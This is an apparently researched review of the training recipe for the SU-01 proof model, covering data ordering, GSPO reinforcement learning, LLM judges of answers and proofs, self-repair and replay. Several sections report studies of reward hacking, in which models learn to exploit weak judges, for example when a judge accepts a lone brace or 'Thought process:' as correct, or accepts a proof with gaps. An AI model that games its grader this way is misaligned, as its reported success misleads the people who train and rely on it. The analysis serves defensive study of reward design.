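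The unfamiliar examples at the start of each pass are meant to push the model towards new ways of building a proof, and the familiar ones at the end are meant to let it settle while keeping it close to what it could already do. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, may have weakened the effect of the unfamiliar examples in the first pass. It rose over the first tenth of training and then gradually fell to a tenth of its peak. If "training" here means the whole run, the rise covered the first 40% of the first pass, so the most unfamiliar examples arrived while the updates were still small.

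### The ordering test

Li and colleagues compared three orders in separate validation experiments. They used AnswerBench and AMO-Bench, a harder set of olympiad-level problems that is also graded only on final answers.

| Model | AnswerBench | AMO-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| P1 before fine-tuning | 69.3% | 41.3% |
| Descending perplexity (unfamiliar first) | 55.8% | 40.0% |
| Random order | 39.5% | 31.0% |
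| Ascending perplexity (familiar first) | 24.3% | 15.0% |

The order made a large difference. On AnswerBench, descending order scored 16 points higher than random order and more than 31 points higher than ascending order. It nearly restored P1's score on AMO-Bench, but on AnswerBench even the best order fell 13.5 points short of P1.

With descending order, the truncation rate was 0.3% on AnswerBench and 0.0% on AMO-Bench. With random order, it was 7.3% and 8.0%, above the 5% warning level. If the truncated responses scored zero, they could explain almost all of the gap between the two orders on AMO-Bench but less than half on AnswerBench. Random order would have reached only 46.8% on AnswerBench even if every truncated response had been correct.

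The test also shows that a model can lose skills even when its answers are rarely truncated. The model trained in descending order almost never ran out of space, yet it scored about a fifth lower than P1 on AnswerBench. A high truncation rate is still good evidence that something has gone wrong.

These experiments used a different data mixture from SU-01's, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Li and colleagues also report only one score for each order and benchmark. But differences this large are unlikely to come from chance alone, especially as Ren and colleagues got fairly stable results when they repeated their own training with different random seeds.

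The cause of the differences is harder to determine. The descending order starts with unfamiliar examples and ends with familiar ones, and the benefit could come entirely from the ending, because a model's most recent training tends to have a strong influence on its behaviour. In ascending order, the model's last training before the test was on the text least like its own.

Some evidence for this explanation comes from other kinds of training. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) links high-perplexity tokens to the loss of old skills. Leaving out the most unexpected 20–24% of tokens nearly eliminated the decline on other tasks. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) trained small models from scratch on text in ascending order of perplexity. The models did well early but got worse in later phases, perhaps because the high-perplexity text at the end was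 often noisy as well as difficult.

Sorting by perplexity could also have sorted the examples by subject. P1 was trained for scientific reasoning, so mathematical responses may have been more familiar to it than chat or code. If so, the descending runs would have ended on mathematics, just before a mathematics test. Li and colleagues don't report how the subjects were distributed in the sorted data. A run that mixed the subjects evenly, or one that used only the familiar examples, would help distinguish these explanations.

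More fundamentally, the test measured final answers, while the fine-tuning was meant to teach proofs. Without ProofBench scores for the three orders, we can't tell whether the descending order taught proof writing better or just changed P1 less.

### Easy first or hard first

Much of the research on ordering favours the opposite approach, curriculum learning, in which a model sees easy examples before hard ones. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a small model should learn simple, reusable steps before it tries to imitate longer or noisier reasoning. In *LLM Complexity* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned from responses by a much larger model. An easy-first schedule based on the paper's own measure of difficulty gave higher average accuracy and shorter responses than random sampling.

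Neither result directly contradicts the SU-01 test, because difficulty and unfamiliarity differ. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison. It fine-tuned three base models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters on 20,000 mathematics examples, and used perplexity as one of its measures. Training from low perplexity to high beat the reverse order in 11 of 15 comparisons, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found.

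However, Jia and colleagues calculated perplexity on the model's own responses, to measure its uncertainty about each problem. Li and colleagues calculated it on the teacher's responses, to measure how much the teacher's writing differed from P1's. The starting models differed too. Base models have much less to lose during fine-tuning, so ending on familiar text may matter less for them.

The effects were also much smaller. In Jia and colleagues' perplexity comparisons, the largest gap between the two directions was about 8 points. No order was best in every comparison, and Mistral-7B did better on four of the five tests when high-perplexity data came first.

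Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no reliable benefit from ordering training problems by difficulty. They generated arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly, by the number of reasoning steps or the number of characters in a puzzle. They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on easy-first, hard-first and mixed schedules for the same number of updates. Accuracy was about the same as with random sampling, in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their problems were much simpler than olympiad proofs, but the result is a good reason to doubt that ordering helps in general.

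Part of the disagreement may come from the learning rate. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) studies the order of training data in a simplified mathematical model. Either easy-first or hard-first training can be better, depending on the settings, but easy-first was better in every case the paper considers once the learning rate was also adjusted. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) finds that the best time to introduce a second type of data depends on how quickly the learning rate falls. The advantage of descending perplexity might therefore shrink or reverse under a different learning rate schedule.

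Scores right after fine-tuning may also be the wrong thing to compare, because reinforcement learning comes next. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* shows that a model that scores better after fine-tuning can end up worse after reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues found that even a model whose accuracy had dropped could do well in later reinforcement learning if it had been fine-tuned on enough examples. SU-01 followed a similar path. Its proof scores rose after fine-tuning, while its AnswerBench score fell to 59.8% and then recovered in the next stage. Li and colleagues did not report how models trained in the other two orders would have fared in that stage.

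## Reinforcement learning on final answers

SU-01's reinforcement learning ran for 200 steps. In the first 96, which Li and colleagues call coarse RL, only a correct final answer earned a reward. The other 104 steps rewarded complete proofs. Both stages used GSPO, which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Mixture-of-experts models often become unstable in this kind of training. Tests by other groups mostly confirm that GSPO helps, though the groups disagree about why. Li and colleagues also froze the router as a precaution, but the evidence that this helps is mixed.

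### The problem pool

The team collected a separate set of problems for reinforcement learning. The physics problems came from P1's olympiad data. Most of the mathematics problems came from the same websites, books and olympiad materials as the fine-tuning examples, and from the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of advanced proofs graded by people.

Li and colleagues removed duplicates, problems that overlapped with the tests, and badly formatted or otherwise unreliable ones. They also had the model attempt the problems and dropped those that were too easy or too hard for it, much as the P1 team had done.

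This left 25,254 problems. Coarse RL used only the 8,967 whose final answers can be checked automatically and reliably. The other 16,287, almost two-thirds of the pool, require a proof or some other open-ended argument and were left for the second stage.

### One training step

In each step, the model writes eight responses to each of 128 problems, 1,024 in all. A response can be up to 160,000 tokens long, about twenty times the limit for the fine-tuning examples, so this is the first part of the recipe in which SU-01 can practise very long searches. Every problem comes with the same instructions to give complete reasoning and a proof, and to put any final answer in a box.

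The system discards a problem if all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong. It therefore works on up to 160 problems at once to fill a batch of 128. It can also save unfinished responses and continue them later, so that a few very long ones don't hold up the rest. A response completed this way can contain text from more than one version of the model.

Each step then uses the 1,024 responses for four parameter updates, presumably with 256 responses each. Over 96 steps, the model generated about 98,000 responses and trained on each of the 8,967 problems about 1.4 times on average.

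### Checking the answers

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, without the partial credit that P1 had received for multi-part problems. Up to three checks decide whether an answer is correct:

1. A program extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares its text with the reference answer.
2. If the texts differ, Math-Verify, a rule-based program for comparing mathematical expressions, tests whether they mean the same thing.
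3. If that fails too, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, makes the decision.

The answer to the problem about sunny lines is {0, 1, 3}. A response that gives this set with different spacing should pass the text comparison. One that gives {3, 1, 0} may need Math-Verify, and one that ends with "none, one or three of the lines" probably needs the language model.

Li and colleagues call this arrangement conservative because the most precise checks come first, but a later check can only turn a rejection into an acceptance. Nearly every wrong answer fails the first two checks and goes to gpt-oss-120b, and any that it accepts earn the full reward. Chen and colleagues had seen scores fall when they used a language model to judge answers while training the larger P1. Comparing a short answer with a reference is fairly easy, and SU-01's answer scores did rise in this stage. But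 the team graded those tests with the same three checks, so the scores wouldn't reveal a weakness in the judge that SU-01 had learned to exploit.

### From rewards to advantages

GSPO turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than the others on the same problem. If rᵢ is the reward of response i, and μ is the average reward of the K responses to that problem (here K = 8), the advantage is

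Aᵢ = rᵢ − μ

Suppose two of the eight responses are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training makes the two correct responses more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, with less weight on each wrong one. When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, so the system discards such problems.

The original GSPO also divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, which would turn +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. SU-01 leaves this step out. The division gives more weight to problems where the responses nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, relative to problems that the model solves half the time. For example, a single correct response out of eight would get about +2.65 instead of +0.875.

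### The sequence ratio and its limits

After the first of the four updates, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. GSPO measures the difference with a ratio. Suppose response i has T tokens. Let pₜ be the probability that the model gave to token t when it wrote the response, and p′ₜ the probability that the updated model gives to the same token, in both cases given the problem and the tokens before it. Then

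sᵢ = exp( [log(p′₁/p₁) + log(p′₂/p₂) + … + log(p′_T/p_T)] ÷ T )

A ratio of 1 means no overall change, and a ratio of 1.001 means that the response's token probabilities have risen by 0.1% on geometric average. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) interprets this ratio as the response's perplexity under the old model divided by its perplexity under the new one.

The division by T makes a great difference for long responses. If a response of 100,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, its total log-probability has risen by

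100,000 × log 1.001 ≈ 100

The whole response has therefore become e¹⁰⁰ times as probable, a factor of more than 10⁴³. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the same ratio means the whole response has become only about 2.7 times as probable. Without the division, no single limit could suit both responses, and changes in a few tokens could make the ratio vary enormously.

Each update adjusts the parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over the problems:

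J = (1 ÷ K) × Σᵢ min( sᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(sᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ )

The sum runs over the K responses. If sᵢ lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the clip function leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the function replaces sᵢ with the nearer limit. For SU-01, ε is 0.001, so the limits are 0.999 and 1.001.

In the example with two correct responses, a correct response's term in the sum increases with its ratio until the ratio reaches 1.001 and the term reaches 0.75075. Above that ratio the term is constant, so the response no longer affects the update. A wrong response likewise stops affecting the update once its ratio falls below 0.999. Taking the minimum allows training to correct mistakes. If an update has made a correct response less probable, that response still affects later updates, however far its ratio has fallen.

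SU-01's clipping limits were fairly loose. Zheng and colleagues used tighter ones, 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, and *Rethinking GSPO* recommends about 0.0003 for fine-tuning an existing model and 0.001 for more aggressive training. The SU-01 team also added no penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, so the main restraints were the clipping and a low learning rate, a tenth of the peak rate in fine-tuning.

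### Whole responses or single tokens

The older method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also compares responses to the same problem, but it gives each token its own ratio, p′ₜ/pₜ, and clips each token separately. Each token's weight in an update is proportional to its own ratio, whereas in GSPO all the tokens in a response share the ratio sᵢ.

Suppose an update raises the probability of one token in a wrong 10,000-token response from 0.01 to 0.05. Its GRPO ratio is then 5. Clipping doesn't limit increases when the advantage is negative, so in the next update this token counts five times as much as one whose probability hasn't changed. In GSPO, the same increase adds only (log 5) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.00016, to the logarithm of the shared ratio.

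Zheng and colleagues argue that GRPO misuses these ratios. The ratios come from importance sampling, a statistical technique that reweights samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another. The technique depends on having many samples, but GRPO has only one at each position in a response, the token that the model wrote, so the ratio mostly adds noise, which accumulates over a long response. They add that if the reward applies to the whole response, the correction should too.

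The researchers tested GSPO and GRPO on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which has the same architecture as SU-01. GSPO scored higher with the same compute, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. They take this as a sign that much of what GRPO learns from is noise.

*HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO treats a long chain of reasoning as a single unit. When the ratio passes the limit, GSPO drops the whole response from the update, including any steps the model could still have learned from.

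### Why the team froze the router

Token ratios are especially noisy in a mixture-of-experts model. If two experts are almost tied for the last place in the router's selection, a tiny change in their scores can swap them. Zheng and colleagues found that about 10% of the experts used for a response changed after a single update. A token's probability can then jump because different parameters compute it, even if the update had nothing to do with that token.

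A token can be sent to different experts even without an update to the model. Training systems usually generate responses with one program and calculate updates with another, which rounds numbers differently. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B through both kinds of program in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* and found that 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer.

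One remedy is routing replay, which records the experts chosen for each token and reuses them during the updates. Zheng and colleagues needed it to make GRPO work on their model, but not for GSPO, which dampens the jumps by averaging over the response. However, *Router Drift Control* (2026) shows that replay changes the direction of training, because it updates the model along routes that the current router might not choose.

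Li and colleagues used GSPO and also froze the router's parameters throughout reinforcement learning. They did this mainly for the second stage, which reuses some responses from earlier versions of the model, because a stable router makes old and new probabilities easier to compare. Freezing is a weaker measure than replay because the router's choices can still change as the layers that feed it change. It also doesn't reduce the rounding differences.

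The best evidence for freezing the router comes from *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which compares two training runs that differ only in whether the router could change. The trainable router concentrated the work on a few experts within 20 steps. The busiest expert's load rose from 6 to 16 times the average, and the share of nearly unused experts rose from 0.5% to 22%. With a frozen router, the loads stayed steady and benchmark scores rose normally. Putting back the original router after step 20 restored the balance without changing the benchmark scores, so the router had drifted but the experts were undamaged.

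However, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that freezing the router made a run stable but lowered its peak performance. In *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried freezing and two versions of replay on a model with 385 million parameters, and none made training stable enough. Li and colleagues report no run with a trainable router, so it's unclear whether SU-01 needed a frozen one or performed worse because of it.

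### Independent tests of GSPO

The evidence for GSPO itself is stronger. Ma and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B model for up to 180 steps, with eight updates per step, and recorded each method's best average score on four mathematics tests.

| Method | Best average score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.8 | Step 120 |
| GSPO | 66.8 | None |
| GRPO with routing replay | 68.1 | None |
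| GSPO with routing replay | 69.0 | None |

GSPO prevented the collapse even without replay, as Zheng and colleagues had claimed. But GRPO with replay did slightly better than GSPO alone, and GSPO with replay did best, so replay still seems to help.

Zhang and colleagues also found that Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score on five mathematics tests fell from 74.2% to 71.5% after training with GRPO but rose to 76.4% with GSPO. In *ARLArena* (2026), which covers training for multi-step agent tasks, clipping whole responses also kept training stable, while two methods with looser clipping improved quickly and then collapsed.

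The reason for GSPO's success is less clear. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without the ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO's success comes mostly from the clipping. This is plausible for SU-01 too, since multiplying by a ratio between 0.999 and 1.001 changes very little.

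A larger challenge came from the Qwen team itself. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as the GSPO paper, shows that a token-level method is a good approximation to optimising whole responses if the model has barely changed since it generated them. In experiments on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, a simple token-level method was the most stable choice when each batch was used for only one update. With several updates per batch, as in SU-01's training, it needed both clipping and routing replay to stay stable. Dividing by the length of the response, which GSPO also does, kept training stable but lowered the scores. These results weaken the claim that token-level ratios are unsound in principle, but they don't show that GSPO is worse, because the experiments didn't include it.

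GSPO can also fail when the responses are too old. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), it scored about one point higher than GRPO on the 2024 AIME, both with nearly fresh responses and with a lag of eight. But with the longer lag, both methods eventually collapsed. Coarse RL probably had a lower risk of collapse because it reused each batch for only four updates and lasted only 96 steps.

### What a correct answer can hide

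The reward measures only the final answer, whichever training method is used. Suppose two of the eight responses to the sunny-line problem end with {0, 1, 3}. One proves it, and the other assumes that no other numbers are possible. Both have an advantage of +0.75, so training makes the unjustified assumption more probable along with the proof. A third response could contain an almost perfect proof but get the answer wrong because of an error in the last line. Its advantage would be −0.25, the same as for a response with no useful ideas.

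Training on final answers is most likely to reward a bad argument when the answer is easy to guess from small cases. Sound reasoning is usually the most reliable way to reach answers that are harder to guess, which may be why SU-01's proof scores also rose during coarse RL.

Some problems have no final answer to check. Problem 2 of IMO 2025, for example, asks for a proof that a certain line is tangent to a circle. Because the conclusion is already in the question, a reward must depend on the argument to distinguish a good response from a bad one.

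## Reinforcement learning on complete proofs

In the last 104 steps of training, which Li and colleagues call refined RL, a solution to a mathematics problem earned a reward only if DeepSeekMath-V2 accepted the whole argument. This stage also trained SU-01 to repair its own failed proofs and returned to hard problems that it had solved only once. The judge is the weak point, because language models still accept many flawed proofs. A wrongly accepted proof probably does the most damage on hard problems, which this stage revisits.

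### A reward for the whole argument

DeepSeekMath-V2 reads the problem and the complete solution, then returns 0 or 1. It does this for every mathematics problem, including those from coarse RL that have checkable answers.

Suppose again that two of eight responses to the sunny-line problem end with the correct answer, one with a proof and one with an unjustified assumption. In coarse RL, both had an advantage of +0.75. If the judge detects the unjustified assumption, only the proof gets a reward of 1. The average reward is then 0.125, so the proof has an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven responses each have −0.125. Training therefore makes the unjustified assumption less likely.

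As Li and colleagues describe it, the judge is not given a reference solution. They don't mention keeping the old answer check, so a convincing argument for a wrong answer might have earned the full reward. This probably didn't happen often, because SU-01's AnswerBench score held steady during the stage.

DeepSeekMath-V2's usual scale has three levels, with 0.5 for a sound proof that has small errors or omissions. Li and colleagues don't explain how they reduced the scale to two levels. If they counted 0.5 as 1, SU-01 could earn the full reward for a proof with small gaps, but if they counted it as 0, the same proof would earn no reward.

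It is also unclear how many times the judge read each proof. Shao and colleagues took a majority vote over eight readings even when they tested proofs written in a single attempt, and they note that more readings catch more real errors. Refined RL generated roughly 100,000 responses, so reading each one eight times would have meant about 800,000 readings, a lot of computation for such a large model on 32 GPUs.

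The judge could process about 32,000 tokens at a time, but a response could be 160,000 tokens long, so the system presumably passed on only the final written solution, without the working.

Li and colleagues say they used DeepSeekMath-V2 "except for physics prompts", but they don't name the reward they used for physics. It was most likely the answer check from coarse RL, because the physics problems came from P1's data, which the P1 team had limited to problems with checkable answers. If so, this stage rewarded rigour only in mathematics.

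### The guard against reward exploitation

A model can learn to write text that confuses its judge instead of better proofs. To prevent this, a filter checks each response for three faults before the judge sees it:

- leaked template tokens, the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, which could make the judge treat part of a solution as an instruction
- unbalanced thinking markers, which normally show where the working ends and the solution begins
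- severe repetition

The system replaces any such response with a safe fallback answer, which presumably earns 0.

Crude tricks can fool some judges. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven models that compare an answer with a reference. One accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems, and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. SU-01's filter, as described, would let both through, since neither contains any of the three faults. But they are unlikely to fool DeepSeekMath-V2. The judge that accepted them has only 1.5 billion parameters, and the much larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially one of the study's 14 tricks.

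A well-formatted proof with a logical gap is much harder to guard against. The sunny-line solution that assumes an edge line without proving it exists has no formatting errors, so only the judge can catch the gap.

### How well language models judge proofs

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, gave 11 models 888 proofs written by language models. Experts with doctoral-level training had already marked each proof as valid or invalid. The results for six of the models show how much judges differ:

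| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

GPT-5.5 missed about a quarter of the invalid proofs, and the two most lenient judges missed more than 60%. On average, the models did about 12 points worse at rejecting invalid proofs when they also had to give a sound reason. This drop matters less for SU-01 because its reward depends only on the verdict.

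These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs that a verifier judged inconsistently when run repeatedly. The mathematical problems were also at undergraduate and doctoral level, and the team did not test DeepSeekMath-V2.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions for models to mark out of 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would give, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two experts agreed at 0.76. No model agreed with the experts at more than 0.53 when it had no reference solution. DeepSeekMath-V2 apparently also worked without one in SU-01's training.

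In one comparison, three of four models still gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many on average, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. DeepSeekMath-V2 may do considerably better, because choosing between 0 and 1 is easier than giving a mark out of 7, and because DeepSeek trained it specifically to judge proofs without a reference.

Pass-or-fail judging seems more manageable. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three cheap open-weight models judge 1,000 solutions using a reference proof and a marking scheme. The strictest rule, which accepts a proof only if all three models pass it, had a precision of 85.5%, so human markers had failed about one in seven accepted proofs.

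The most encouraging result comes from *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving research-level results. Its GPT-5.5 verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. A strict judge can evidently be reliable, but the sample is small. Even if 10% of a judge's acceptances were wrong, it would have about a one-in-six chance of making no mistakes in 17.

Judges also struggle with false statements. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026) is to prove an "if and only if" claim about minimum spanning trees, although one direction is false. Some judges took marks off solutions that pointed this out with a counterexample. On a false statement in abstract algebra, the judges rewarded invented proofs that human markers scored 0.

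This matters for SU-01 because many of its problems came from the web. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a 4-billion-parameter proof model, reports that questionable statements were common in a collection from Art of Problem Solving, one of SU-01's sources. Li and colleagues filtered out unreliable problems, but SU-01 could have been rewarded for inventing proofs of any false statements that remained.

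### Training against an imperfect judge

A judge's error rate may change during training, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge accepts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to answer medical questions using rewards from a weak judge. At first, about 39% of the credit they gained was undeserved, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. On an independent benchmark, one model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, the score kept improving.

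*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a task where the true score could be calculated exactly. The model had to explain an access-control decision by naming the facts that determined it. One judge checked that the named facts were sufficient but did not penalize unnecessary ones, so the model learned to pad its explanations. The judge's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

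Neither study involved proofs, but a judge that misses gaps in a proof similarly scores it too high. A rising reward alone therefore wouldn't show that SU-01's proofs were getting better.

Lyu and colleagues can often predict which weakness a model will exploit first. For each pattern, they multiply the share of responses that contain it by the share of those responses that the judge accepts. In all 12 of their main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest product.

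The same calculation suggests that, for SU-01, common gaps that the judge usually catches can be more dangerous than rare ones that it almost always misses. Suppose 5% of the 1,024 responses in a step contain a certain kind of gap, and the judge overlooks it one time in five. About ten responses per step then earn an undeserved reward. If another kind of gap appears in only 0.1% of responses, and the judge overlooks it nine times in ten, it leads to about one undeserved reward per step.

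There is some evidence that SU-01 did more than learn to exploit flaws in DeepSeekMath-V2, the model that graded its proofs in training. Its score on the Advanced half of ProofBench rose from 25.2% to 38.1% during this stage. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded that test, so tricks that work only on DeepSeekMath-V2 would not have raised the score, although both graders could miss the same errors.

### Repairing failed proofs

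When the average reward for a problem is below 0.5, the system turns its failed responses into new prompts. Each prompt contains the original problem, one failed solution, and instructions to criticise the argument, fix its errors, fill in missing justifications and write a complete solution. Li and colleagues call this self-refinement.

For example, if three of eight responses succeed, the average is 0.375 and the five failures become repair prompts, but if four succeed, the average is exactly 0.5 and none of the four failures do.

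The system stores these repair prompts in a buffer, and they make up about 20% of later batches. Any ordinary problems they displace go back into a separate buffer so they aren't lost. Six problems with five failures each would provide 30 repair prompts, more than one batch needs.

DeepSeekMath-V2 also judges the repaired proofs, but a failed repair does not become another repair prompt. Otherwise, the model could spend many updates on problems that are still too hard for it.

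The prompts, as described, omit the judge's criticism, so SU-01 has to find the fault itself. This is good practice for test-time scaling, where it also has no outside judge.

Using only rejected solutions is risky because even the better judges in Kong and colleagues' tests rejected about a fifth of valid proofs. If DeepSeekMath-V2 rejects a valid proof, SU-01 is prompted to repair a proof that is already correct. The exercise also gives the model little practice in leaving valid proofs unchanged, although its earlier fine-tuning included examples of checking solutions.

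Repair training may help mainly when the model has several attempts to improve a proof. Qu and colleagues tested a related method, in which a model writes part of its reasoning, receives a summary of its progress and continues from there. A model trained this way did about as well in a single turn as one trained normally, but it improved more over repeated turns. SU-01's repair prompts involve a different task, so this result supports the idea only indirectly.

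### Replaying rare successes

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually discards a response soon after training on it. *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025), co-written by SU-01 project leader Yafu Li, proposed storing successful responses and training on them again. Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, this method raised average scores over ordinary reinforcement learning by 3.5 points on mathematics and 7.6 points on other reasoning tests.

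The team first studied which responses were worth keeping. Bad reasoning can reach a correct answer by luck, and training repeatedly on such a response reinforces the bad reasoning. In one case, models started writing invalid code blocks in their solutions to mathematics problems, and the team traced this to stored responses with high entropy.

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the entropy at that position is

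H = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …)

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. The average entropy of a whole response tended to be lower when a language model judged its reasoning to be sound. Zhan and colleagues therefore replay the successful response with the lowest average entropy.

SU-01 uses a simplified version:

1. A problem enters storage when exactly one of its eight responses succeeds.
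2. When the system returns to the problem, it adds a stored success to the new responses. If it has several, it uses the one with the lowest entropy under the current model, estimated from the 16 most probable tokens at each position.
3. The problem leaves storage when at least four of eight new responses succeed.

ExGRPO also transforms the ratio for replayed responses, to keep the model from losing variety in its reasoning. SU-01 leaves this out.

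The other large difference is the choice of problems. When Zhan and colleagues trained separate models on easy, medium and hard problems, the medium ones helped most, so ExGRPO favours problems that the model solves about half the time. SU-01 stores only problems that it solved once in eight attempts. The two choices may be compatible, because a medium problem usually produces both successes and failures anyway, while a hard problem may need a stored success to provide a useful comparison.

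Li and colleagues argue that a rare success is safer to replay in this stage than in coarse RL, because the judge has read the entire proof. That is true, but hard problems also make the judge's mistakes matter more. Suppose that a judge accepts 95% of valid proofs and only 5% of flawed ones. If half of the model's proofs are valid, just 5% of the accepted ones are flawed. If only one proof in twenty is valid, half of the accepted ones are flawed:

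0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for valid proofs

0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for flawed proofs

Even with a very good judge, the storage could therefore fill with many bad proofs, and replay would train the model on them again. Selecting for low entropy may help remove some, but only when more than one success is stored.

Experiments by Lyu and colleagues point to the same danger. Their models exploited the judge only on hard problems, where an undeserved success is often the only success in its group and so has a large advantage. SU-01's formula weakens this effect by not dividing by the standard deviation, but a lone success out of eight still has an advantage of +0.875, compared with +0.25 for each success when six of the eight succeed.

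Partial credit offers another way to learn from hard problems. Qu and colleagues had a judge mark each proof from 0 to 7, using a scheme Gemini 3 Pro had written for that problem. Two incomplete proofs can then earn different marks, so the model can learn from a group that contains no complete proof. SU-01's method needs no marking schemes, but it gives all failed proofs the same reward, however promising they are.

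### How a batch fits together

Each batch has 128 prompts. Repair prompts take up 20%, and replay takes up a quarter of the rest:

- repair: 0.20 × 128 = 25.6
- replay: 0.25 × (128 − 25.6) = 25.6
- fresh: 128 − 25.6 − 25.6 = 76.8

A typical batch therefore has about 77 fresh, 26 repair and 26 replay prompts, which add up to one too many because of rounding. These are targets, and at the start of the stage there would be nothing yet to repair or replay.

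The 104 steps used about 8,000 fresh prompts, less than a third of the 25,254 problems in the pool. Many problems probably never appeared as fresh prompts, and few can have appeared often. Storage would then rarely hold more than one proof of the same problem, unless replay attempts produced more.

The combined objective is

J_refined = (1 − ρ) × J_fresh + ρ × J_replay

with ρ = 0.25. J_fresh is the average of the GSPO quantity J over groups of new responses, and J_replay is its average over groups that include a stored proof. The formula has no separate term for repair prompts, which presumably belong to J_fresh because their responses are new.

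To see what replay adds, suppose that SU-01 returns to a stored problem and fails every time. Every advantage is then zero, so training would learn nothing from the group. Now put the stored proof in place of one failure, as ExGRPO does. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, and their average is 0.125. The stored proof has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure has −0.125, so training makes the proof more probable and the failures less probable. (If the system adds the stored proof to eight new responses instead, the advantages are +0.889 and −0.111.)

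An earlier version of the model wrote the stored proof, so the GSPO ratio compares the current model's token probabilities with that version's. With the usual clipping, the proof stops affecting the update once its ratio passes 1.001, but replaying it still raises its probability if later training has lowered it. Replay therefore helps the model keep a rare proof without pushing the model towards that proof indefinitely.

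### No separate tests of the additions

Li and colleagues report scores only before and after the whole stage, so the separate effects of the proof reward, the repair prompts and the replay are unknown. One of them could account for almost all of the improvement, or could even have reduced it.

The researchers also don't compare refined RL with another 104 steps of coarse RL. Proof scores had risen during coarse RL too, so some of the later gain might have come from longer training alone. The model card, *SU-01*, lists the script for refined RL among the released code, so a group with enough hardware could rerun it with one addition removed at a time.

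## Repeated solving, checking and repair at test time

SU-01 reached its gold-level scores in mathematics with a loop that follows a procedure Yichen Huang and Lin Yang published in July 2025. The procedure raised three commercial models from below bronze to gold level on IMO 2025. It can use millions of tokens on one problem. Its main weakness is that the same model writes the proof and judges it, and models tend to overlook their own mistakes.

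### The procedure of Huang and Yang

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, use one language model as both solver and verifier, with separate instructions for each role. The solver writes a solution, then reviews and improves it. The verifier checks the result step by step and lists the faults in a bug report. An optional step removes mistaken complaints from the report. The solver then uses the report to revise the solution, and the verifier checks it again. The procedure accepts a solution only after it passes five checks.

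Under the solver's instructions, a correct answer with flawed reasoning counts as a failure. If the model can't find a complete proof, it should present whatever partial results it can prove, such as one case of the problem, and not guess at the rest.

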